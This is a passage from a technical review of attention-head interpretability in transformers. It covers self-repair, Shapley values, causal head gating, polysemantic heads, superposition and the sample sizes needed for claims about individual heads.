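A component can appear to compensate for a missing head without doing anything new. Suppose one head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. The two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the name promoted by the name movers behave roughly like this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to them.

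Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. Most ablations compare only two states, intact and removed, so they can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds steadily to its input. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal in an upstream component by degrees. They used a scale $\lambda$ on which 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the signals for two opposite answers, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They found that a downstream component's contribution to the right answer approximately follows a straight line:

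$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with its own contribution of 0.1 and a slope $\gamma$ of −0.3 contributes −0.2 in the intact model, 0.1 at the halfway point and 0.4 when the signal is reversed. An ordinary ablation would make the component appear to change from harmful to helpful. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights.

They tested this mainly on neurons and similar small components in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 components downstream of the signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit the pattern, all as counterweights. The relationship does not hold when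 the signal goes beyond its normal range.

If they are right, these components follow a stable rule even though their contributions change. Every backup head is similar, since the ablation changes its input but not its weights. But labels such as "name mover" usually describe what a head contributes, which depends on the other heads.

### From "no effect" to "no role"

Because of self-repair, McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant. They add that important components may be more likely to be robust to ablation.

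Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only sort heads into important and unimportant. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Repair is more likely to mislead studies of borderline heads and of narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

Studying the intact model more closely may not distinguish a backup head from a useless one. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a useless head. The difference appears only after the main heads are removed. Their method therefore measures each candidate's effect with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows.

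On GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best method Gong and colleagues tried on the intact model scored 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then removed sets of three other heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The score fell to about 40 percent, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

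The method needs only two runs of the test per candidate, but researchers must already know the main heads. Otherwise, they would have to search through combinations of heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, and testing every pair would still not reveal a function that three heads share.

### Averaging over contexts with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides credit among players who cooperate. To apply it to heads, imagine starting with no heads and adding them one by one in a random order. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins, over all possible orders:

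$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_\pi^h\cup\{h\}\big) - v\big(P_\pi^h\big)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of heads, $P_\pi^h$ is the set of heads that come before $h$ in the order $\pi$, and $v$ is the model's performance with a given set of heads, relative to having none.

Suppose either of two heads is enough on its own, so performance is 0 with neither and 1 with one or both. The first head added raises performance by 1, and the second adds nothing. Each head comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Scoring each head by removing it alone from the intact pair would give both a score of 0.

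| How the heads combine | Effect of removing one from the pair | Effect of adding one to neither | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each does half | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value gives backup heads their share of the credit, but its averaging hides how heads interact. All three pairs in the table get the same values, so a value of ½ doesn't show whether a head has a replacement, has an effect only in combination with another head, or works independently.

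Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the model's performance with all $2^N$ subsets of heads, which is impossible even for the 144 heads of a small model. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) instead removed heads in randomly sampled orders. One complete order for 144 heads takes 145 evaluations on 512 examples each, or about 74,000 runs of the model. To save time, they stopped each order once fewer than half of the heads remained, and stopped testing a head once it was very probably not harmful. Stopping the orders early lowers the estimated contribution of backup heads, which matter mainly after other heads have been removed.

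Shapley values can be negative, whereas Michel and colleagues' gradient score ignores the direction of an effect. Held and Yang used Shapley values to find harmful heads in a multilingual model trained to compare sentences in English. Removing four to nine of these heads per language raised accuracy in all 15 languages they tested, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. One head helped in Swahili and hurt in the other 14 languages, so the sign of a head's average contribution can depend on the input.

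Larger models have more heads, and each run takes more compute. According to *CoKV* (2025), which uses head importance to decide how much memory to give each head, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of heads and to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. *CoKV* reduces the work by averaging over head subsets of only a few sizes.

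### Causal head gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) use training to find a set of heads that works well together, then look at how a head's place in that set changes. They freeze the model's weights, give each head a gate between 0 and 1 just before the output projection, and train the gates to make the right text as probable as possible. This takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters, and works on any collection of texts.

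On its own, a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The model may need the head, or the head may do nothing and the gate may simply have had no reason to close. Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates twice with opposite pressures:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda\sum_h \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{g_h}{1-g_h}\right)$$

The left-hand sum is the ordinary loss for predicting text $y$ after prompt $x$. The right-hand sum is large when gates are open. A positive $\lambda$ rewards open gates and gives the values $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ rewards closed gates and gives $G^-$. Clipping keeps the effect of this reward small, so it mainly determines the gates of heads that make little difference to the prediction. Nam and colleagues start both fits from the gates obtained in an initial fit with $\lambda = 0$.

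| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1-G^-)$ | No change |

A facilitating head stays open even under pressure to close, and an interfering head stays closed even under pressure to open. An irrelevant head follows the pressure. With $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$, for example, a head scores 0.05 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.90 for irrelevance. (One passage of the paper prints the irrelevance formula with $G^+$ and $G^-$ swapped, which would give this head a score near zero.)

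Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, common-sense questions and a set of grammatical tasks. When they opened and closed individual gates in order of their scores, the probability of the correct text rose or fell as expected from the heads' classes. But they kept the other gates at their fitted $G^+$ values, so the test confirms each head's class only in the context where they had measured it.

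They repeated every fit with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5, as a range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 | 0.0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 | 0.0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 |
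| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 |

Eighty-four percent of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one fit, but few did so in every fit. These fits all used the same model weights, and only the fitting of the gates varied. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again for each seed, so their models also differed between seeds.

Some heads facilitated at some times and interfered at others. On syntax in Llama-3.2-1B, 72.1 percent of heads facilitated at least once and 57.2 percent interfered at least once. These figures add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent of the heads must have done both. The same calculation gives at least 19 percent in each of the other three models.

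Backup heads would produce much of this variation. When two heads are interchangeable, the pressure to close gates should leave only one of them open, as with Voita and colleagues' gates, and which one stays open may be random. The open head then counts as facilitating and the other as irrelevant. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each enough for the task.

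Still, the 84 percent figure needs some care, because the share of heads that matter "at least once" can only grow with more seeds, and some gates may change because of noise in the fitting. In a typical fit on syntax, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating. If that quarter had been random each time, about 94 percent of heads would have been facilitating at least once in ten fits, and almost none in all ten. The actual figures were about 70 percent and 1 percent, so the fits overlapped more than random choices would. Many more heads were facilitating in every fit on mathematics. These are better candidates for stable roles, though the method doesn't show what they compute.

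### Following instructions and learning from examples

Causal head gating doesn't distinguish heads that recognise a task, such as giving opposites, from heads that help find the answer. To separate them, Nam and colleagues wrote each task in two formats, one with ten worked examples and the other with an instruction and a single example. They then fitted one set of gates that preserves performance in one format and destroys it in the other:

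$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

One experiment used the six tasks on which Todd and colleagues had identified heads that carry task information, fitting the gates on five and testing them on the sixth. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gates fitted to disable the ten-example format reduced accuracy in that format to zero on the new task, but performance with instructions often survived. In many cases, gates could also disable performance with instructions while sparing performance with examples. The model therefore seems to use partly different heads to recognise a task from instructions and from examples.

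The separation was clean in both directions for translating English into French and for changing verbs from present to past tense, but it failed in both directions for antonyms. For making singular nouns plural, it worked in only one direction. Accuracy fell only from 98 to 92 percent when the gates preserved the ten-example format, but from 98 to 21 percent when they preserved the instruction format.

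Performance held up on three of the six tasks with instructions and on four with examples. Nam and colleagues suggest that some heads help both to recognise a task and to carry it out. The objective also rewards anything that makes the unwanted answers improbable, so the gates may have disrupted how the model handles a prompt format without isolating the heads that learn from examples.

### Sets in which any ten heads will do

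Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, define a circuit as the smallest set of heads such that, after the whole set is removed, putting back any $K$ of its members restores enough performance. With $K = 10$, a set of 30 heads would qualify only if every group of ten restored enough performance. The heads in such a set can substitute for one another, which is nearly the opposite of each having an exclusive role.

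They searched for these sets in Gemma-9B, using grammatical agreement, simple sums and arithmetic word problems. The search first finds the layers whose removal hurts performance most. It then puts back random groups of heads from those layers and discards the worst group if it performs too badly. Each step tries only ten random groups, so the search can't guarantee that every group of ten heads would work.

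The threshold for "enough" is also low. Chowdhary and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could separate right from wrong statements using the model's final layer. For sums, its accuracy was 0.99 with the full model and 0.55 without the heads in the critical layers. They required the restored heads to close only a quarter of that gap, to reach 0.66. Meeting this threshold shows that the information is partly decodable, but the model itself might still answer badly.

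The heads for grammar were mostly in the early layers, those for word problems were in both early and later layers, and those for sums were spread throughout the model. Chowdhary and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of heads they share divided by the number that either task uses. With a loose threshold for including heads, grammar and sums overlapped by about 20 percent. With a stricter threshold, they overlapped by about 9 percent, compared with 10 percent for sums and word problems. The heads that the search selected most consistently hardly overlapped, even between the two arithmetic tasks.

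Chowdhary and colleagues take the small overlap between different tasks' sets of heads as evidence that each task has its own dedicated "super-heads". But small sets rarely overlap much by chance. Two random sets that each contained 5 percent of a model's heads would have an overlap of less than 3 percent. The search also found somewhat different heads in different trials, which the researchers attribute to several equivalent circuits for the same task. The measured overlap between two tasks may therefore depend partly on which of those circuits the search found.

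## Can one head do several jobs, or several heads share one?

When researchers prune or ablate heads, other heads can take over the lost roles. Even in an intact model, a function may not belong to a single head, because training doesn't require each head to have exactly one job. A head is polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs on different inputs, and monosemantic if it does only one. In attention superposition, several heads share a job that none of them visibly does alone.

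### One head with several jobs

A head can have several jobs because it compares positions in many ways at once. The dot product of a query and a key is a sum with one term for each number in them:

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} (a_r\cdot x_i)(b_r\cdot x_j)$$

Here $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the $r$-th rows of the query and key matrices. The large terms may come from matching repeated words in one text and line breaks in another. The head's output also has many dimensions, so the head can write the results of different jobs in different directions.

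In 2023 researchers found a head with three behaviours in a four-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. The head sometimes attended to the last few tokens, sometimes acted as an induction head, and sometimes attended from a line break in code to an earlier line break with deeper indentation. The researchers wrote prompts for each behaviour and made the head attend only to the start token at the position where it should matter. The share of correct top predictions fell from 93 to 25 percent for induction, from 100 to 4 percent for indentation and from 100 to 80 percent for recent tokens. The model therefore relied on this head for all three behaviours, at least on prompts written to bring them out.

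*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had identified it as one of the heads that measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text it also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the pieces of years, since the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three behaviours. But the description "joins the pieces of years" was incomplete, because when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

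Earlier work tested another head on multiple-choice questions and found that it picks out the right answer. That label was too narrow, since none of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single, broad job, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

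Luger and colleagues also found a head with a function that clearly depends on meaning. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them did not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. This requires information about which cities belong to which country. The head's behaviour was much less clear-cut on ordinary text, and they think they have isolated only part of what it does. The test measured only attention, so it doesn't show what the model uses the head for.

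### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small to estimate how common polysemantic heads are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A penalty during training pushes it to use only a few features for each vector. Researchers work out what each feature represents by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

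Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the heads' joined outputs, $z$, before the output projection:

$$z = \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(z)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(z)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(z)$ is the error. Because $z$ has a separate block of numbers for each head, so does every $d_i$. The length of head $k$'s block, divided by the total length of all the blocks, gives that head's share of the feature:

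$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If the blocks for three heads have lengths 3, 1 and 0, the heads' shares are 75, 25 and 0 percent.

For each head, they inspected the ten features in which its share was largest. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two different jobs. They checked one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 2 in layer 10 (counting from zero) suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses. On prompts written for each task, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

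The 90 percent estimate depends on a strict criterion. On average across layers, 80 percent of the features that Kissane and colleagues sampled were interpretable. If each of a head's ten features independently had an 80 percent chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable for only about 11 percent of heads, even if every head had a single job. The features probably aren't independent, and those most closely tied to a head may be clearer than average, so this doesn't refute the estimate. But some heads may have failed the test because of the autoencoder. The count also depends on how broadly one defines a job. If a head's ten features each track a different topic, it could have ten jobs or the single job of tracking topics.

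This survey found more than one role for most of the heads, which is different from finding no role that people can identify. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites an earlier account of the survey as failing to interpret more than 90 percent of the heads.

The features also showed that heads with the same label are not always interchangeable. Heads 1 and 5 in layer 5 are both induction heads and had seemed to do the same job, but head 1 mostly continues a sequence when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. Kissane and colleagues took texts with such matches and changed the earlier passage so that only one token matched. Head 1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

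### Heads whose outputs cancel

Superposition is harder to detect than polysemanticity because the evidence is in the sum of several heads' outputs. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of France is", and only two heads affect the answer. Head A adds 1 to the logit for "Paris" and 3 to the logit for "London". Head B adds 1 to "Paris" and subtracts 3 from "London".

| Heads present | Paris | London | Lead of Paris |
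|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Only B | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two heads contribute equally to the right answer. Yet removing A doubles the lead of "Paris", and removing B makes the model answer "London". Anyone ablating one head at a time would conclude that A is harmful and B is essential, and A would look like a head for London to anyone who listed the words it promotes.

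Removing A does −2 units of damage and removing B does 4. These add up to 2, the same damage as removing both, so measuring the interaction between the heads wouldn't reveal the problem. The shared job becomes visible only when the two outputs are added and the terms for "London" cancel.

Models may learn arrangements like this when they have more jobs than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023 describes small one-layer transformers that had to learn many rules about pairs of words. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier, the next word might be "mind" after "in" but "bay" after "at". A single head can't follow both rules without mistakes. It attends to "keep" in both cases and copies over information that depends only on "keep", so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" each time. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least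 two heads.

The July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) explains how two heads can follow many such rules perfectly. At the word "in", the first head attends to "in" itself and always promotes "mind". If "keep" appeared earlier, the second head attends to it and adds nothing, so "mind" stays likely. Otherwise, the second head also attends to "in" and subtracts exactly what the first head added. The first head never attends to "keep", so its attention pattern doesn't show the rule it helps carry out.

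Trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head doing part of the job for some of the rules. Once Anthropic's researchers understood the mechanism, they were no longer sure that "superposition" was the best word for it.

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), fitted five artificial attention functions into two heads. The arrangement resembled the way small networks pack many features into a few neurons, but only when each function read from and wrote to a small part of the residual stream. The model received the five attention patterns ready-made and learned only how to mix them. In a real transformer, each head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, which may limit what it can share.

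### Evidence from larger models

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer transformer. They replaced an attention layer with 100,000 learned features, each of which could move information using its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret.

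A more flexible model should fit at least as well as a restricted one, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. Jermyn and colleagues treat the difference as moderate evidence for superposition. They also found that one autoencoder covering two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They take this as a sign that functions extend across layers, but this could also happen if heads in both layers carried copies of the same information.

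He et al. replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B with thousands of small units, each writing in a single direction. They estimate that about a quarter of the units correspond to several original heads. For instance, one unit continues repeated phrases only when the next word is "you", and two heads of Pythia-160M share its work almost equally.

But each of those heads is recognisable as an induction head on its own, whereas superposition is supposed to hide a shared job from anyone looking at single heads. Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, suspect that superposition exists but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. They also point out that polysemantic heads don't imply superposition. If a neuron has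 two meanings, other neurons are needed to distinguish them, because a neuron writes in only one direction. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can tell its jobs apart without using other heads.

### Signals spread over many heads

Some information is present in many heads. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, studied how well errors in DeepSeek-7B-Chat's confidence on multiple-choice questions can be predicted from the outputs of its 960 heads. They trained a separate small network on each head's output to predict the error for each option. If the model gives an option probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ when the option is right and $-p$ when it is wrong.

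The best single head had an $R^2$ of only 0.085, meaning that it accounted for 8.5 percent of the variation, and the average was 0.022. Miao and colleagues ranked the heads and added up their scores. The top 48 heads supplied only 15.8 percent of the total, and reaching 80 percent took 526 heads.

The signal may be less spread out than it looks from these figures. An average of 0.022 over 960 heads adds up to about 21, but the total couldn't exceed 1 if the heads carried separate information. Many of them must therefore carry the same information, and a much smaller set might recover most of it. The signal is also weak everywhere. A simpler, linear predictor that used 100 directions from the whole residual stream reached only 0.06 to 0.07 in the later layers, though its score was still rising as Miao and colleagues added directions. These tests measure whether the signal can be decoded, so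 they don't show which heads the model uses to judge its answers.

Attention heads have to share space in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each of the 144 heads writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. These subspaces would take up 9,216 dimensions if none of them overlapped, but the stream has only 768.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured this overlap from the weights alone. They compare two subspaces $S$ and $S'$ by finding the pair of directions, one in each, with the smallest angle between them, then the next-closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The score is

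$$\mathrm{PK}(S,S') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The score ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 64 for identical ones. If two subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise at right angles, the score is 10. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ on average.

Comparing what one head writes with what a later head reads recovered several known connections. In the Mary-and-John task, certain heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the output of one of these heads overlapped strongly with the queries of a name mover and two backups. The outputs of previous-token heads overlapped with the keys of induction heads, as the account of induction predicts. The output of one previous-token head overlapped strongly with the keys of many later heads, so that head might perform a single operation and still contribute to many functions.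 But overlapping weights show only that one head could pass information to another, and whether it does depends on the text.

### Why researchers still study heads

Heads have a practical advantage over features because they are part of the architecture. Everyone who studies GPT-2 small works with the same 144 heads, whereas features depend on the autoencoder's dictionary size, penalty and training. Researchers can also remove a head exactly, while removing a feature leaves behind the part of the layer's output that the autoencoder failed to capture.

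Each head also computes its own attention pattern, so jobs that depend on the same kind of match can end up in the same head. Jermyn and colleagues let their features use any heads, and the features for induction still relied mainly on the known induction heads. Some heads may have one dominant function, including Kissane and colleagues' 14 candidates and the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that copies relevant content.

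The strongest argument for features is that they can explain what head-level studies leave open. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but didn't work out what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues hypothesized from their features that it records whether the name came before or after "and". They tested this by replacing the relevant attention outputs with ones from other prompts. Outputs from prompts with different names and added filler, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, while outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 percent.

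Features can require many extra parameters, however, and they leave out part of the model's behaviour. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's version raised the loss 1 to 24 percent as much as zeroing that output did. The units from He and colleagues describe where information comes from as well as what a layer writes, but each replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original. Features can also split up a function that is simpler to describe as a whole. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next word, though a single description of an induction head would cover them all.

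Autoencoders trained on attention outputs also don't show why heads attend where they do. Kamath and colleagues therefore break each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. Luger and colleagues applied this method to a head that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution came from matching the vowel sounds, so the head was continuing a rhyme much as an induction head continues a phrase. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead divides the space of queries and keys into small parts, some of which correspond to categories of meaning. These methods still start from individual heads, but they treat each one as a collection of smaller matching rules.

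Studying groups of heads is an alternative that takes less compute. Groups need no dictionary, researchers can remove them exactly, and they can capture a job that several heads share. But the right group is hard to find among so many combinations, and removing it also removes every other job its heads do. If researchers removed all the heads that measure line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they would also remove one that helps it read years and long words.

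## How many examples does a claim about a head need?

A single prompt can support a local explanation, but a global claim about a head concerns its average effect over many inputs. Removing the head may make the model's answer wrong on one question and right on another. How many examples researchers need depends on how large the average effect is and how much the effect varies between inputs. A few hundred can be enough to find the strongest heads for a narrow task, but it can take thousands to show that a head has a small effect or none.

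### Measuring a loss of one point

Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions, remove a head and ask the same questions again. Removing the head turns 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 1 percentage point. If each of those 50 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20 percent of the time.

To work out a large enough sample, let $b$ be the share of answers that the removal breaks and $c$ the share that it repairs. Count each broken answer as 1, each repaired answer as −1 and each unchanged one as 0. The average is $b-c$, which is the loss of accuracy, and the variance is $b+c-(b-c)^2$. The number of examples is then approximately

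$$n \approx \left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}}\right)^2\,\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

The first $z$ limits the risk $\alpha$ of a false alarm when the head has no average effect, and is 1.96 for the usual risk of 5 percent. The second sets the power, the chance of detecting the loss if it is real, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent. With $b = 0.03$ and $c = 0.02$, the fraction is 499 and the squared sum is 7.85, so the test takes about 3,900 examples.

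That is enough for one head that the researchers chose in advance. If they tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and none had any effect, about seven would still appear significant at the 5 percent level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For 144 heads, this raises the first $z$ from 1.96 to 3.58 and the sample to about 9,700 examples. Testing each example once on the intact model and once with each head removed takes about 1.4 million runs.

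| Answers broken | Answers repaired | Loss (points) | Examples, one head | Examples, 144 heads | Examples, 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1 | 3,900 | 9,700 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 0% | 1 | 780 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 7% | 2% | 5 | 270 | 680 | 840 |
| 22% | 2% | 20 | 39 | 98 | 120 |

The number of examples needed depends far more on the size of the effect than on the number of heads. Going from 144 heads to 1,024 raises it by only about a quarter, while detecting a loss of 20 points takes about a hundredth as many examples as detecting a loss of 1 point. Detecting a loss also takes more examples when pruning a head repairs some answers while breaking others. If pruning breaks 3 percent of answers and repairs 2 percent, detecting the loss takes five times as many examples as when it breaks 1 percent and repairs none, although the net loss is 1 point in both cases.

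The formula is least reliable for the smallest samples. With 39 examples, only about nine answers would change, so an exact test would be safer. The Bonferroni correction is strict. Looser corrections limit the share of false alarms among the heads that pass, so they suit a first search better than a claim about one particular head.

### Using log-probability instead of accuracy

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, while the log-probability of the right answer can move on every example, even on tasks the model already fails. If the average fall is $\delta$ and its standard deviation across examples is $\sigma$, the number of examples is

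$$n \approx \left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}}\right)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

In the example of a 1-point loss, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy is about 22 times the loss. If removing the same head lowers the log-probability by 0.05 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the ratio is 10, and about 780 examples are enough instead of 3,900.

A continuous measure doesn't always need fewer examples, because a few extreme losses can dominate it. If one example in a thousand lost a further 20 nats, the average fall would rise to 0.07 nats and the variance would more than double. A sample of 300 would miss all such examples about three quarters of the time. Sheth and colleagues had this difficulty when scoring heads on reasoning problems.

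### Finding the examples where a head matters

Detecting a head's effect also takes more examples when its function is rare. For example, a head might matter only for ambiguous pronouns, which decide the answer in 2 percent of a general test set. Removing it might break 32 percent of those answers and repair 2 percent, while breaking 1 percent of the other answers and repairing another 1 percent. Detecting the overall loss of 0.6 points would then take about 5,700 examples, or about 14,000 with the correction for testing 144 heads.

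A test set containing only ambiguous pronouns would need about 55 examples, even with the correction. This is a strong reason to build tests around a suspected function instead of relying on a general dataset. But researchers have to define "ambiguous pronoun" before they see which answers change. If they start from the changed answers and look for something they have in common, almost any head can seem to have a role.

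### Why some studies need so few

Several studies from 2026 found that a few hundred examples or fewer were enough to identify important heads. In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, Du, Duan and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help a model find when an event happens in a video. They blocked one head at a time from passing information from the video to the words of the question, and measured how much the overlap between the model's predicted time interval and the true one fell. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 200 examples gave the same top five heads as 500. With 50 examples, three of the top five were the same, and the other two were among the top eight in the full ranking.

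Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, studied questions that need more than one document. To find Princess Augusta's paternal grandmother, for instance, a search system must first find out who her father was. They scored each head of an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for searching, by how much attention it directed from the question to the linking clue. The top eight heads matched their final choice after 100 examples from one dataset and 250 from another. However, they chose from the 32 heads of a single layer and scored attention without removing any heads.

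Le, Yin and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of sample size in *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*. Their model has 576 heads and writes out its reasoning before predicting how a customer will rate a product. They scored each head for retrieval much as Patel and colleagues did. Samples of 100 examples gave nearly the same top 29 heads as all 500, with an overlap score equivalent to 28 shared heads. Samples of 400 gave exactly the same list as all 500.

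Some of that agreement is automatic, because the smaller samples came from the same 500 examples. Le and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which draws new samples of 500 from the original examples and allows repeats. Twenty-eight of the top 29 heads (96.6 percent) made the top 29 again in at least 900 of 1,000 draws. This shows that the list doesn't depend on a few unusual examples, but not whether a different kind of text would give the same list.

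These results are compatible with the calculation of 9,700 examples because they concern a few strong heads on one narrow task. Du and colleagues found that removing most heads had almost no effect or helped slightly, while removing a few had a much larger effect. In Le and colleagues' model, the top 5 percent of heads accounted for about 78 percent of the total score. With gaps that large, noise rarely moves a weak head into the top group.

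If removing a head changes 5 percent of a model's answers, the standard error of its effect on accuracy is about 1.6 points with 200 examples. A head whose removal lowers accuracy by 10 points will usually stand out, but heads with effects of 1 and 2 points will often swap places in the ranking. The same sample can therefore give a reliable list of the top heads but an almost random order for the rest.

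Practical uses also tolerate some mistakes in choosing heads. Du and colleagues used the top five heads' attention to choose which part of a video the model should watch again, which raised their overlap measure from 59.4 to 61.9. Using the heads ranked sixth to tenth instead still raised it to 60.6, and using five heads chosen from only 50 examples raised it to 61.5.

A stable ranking can also miss a group of heads that matters about as much as the group it identifies. Le and colleagues made a second ranking, based on how much attention each head directed from the final rating to the model's judgement of whether the product suited the customer. At most one of the top 29 heads in this ranking was also in the top 29 for retrieval. Yet on held-out examples, replacing either group's outputs with their averages raised the loss about 5 to 12 times as much as doing the same to random heads.

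### Calibration size and the entropy score

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, tested how the number of examples affects pruning. They combined Michel and colleagues' gradient score with attention entropy, which is low when a head's attention is concentrated. The combined score is

$$S_h = \alpha\,\hat I_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat E_h)$$

where $\hat I_h$ is the gradient score and $\hat E_h$ the entropy, both rescaled so that the lowest head gets 0 and the highest gets 1. In this formula, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a head with a gradient score of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.1 scores 0.55. A head with a gradient score of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.9 scores only 0.30, so it goes first even though its gradient score is higher.

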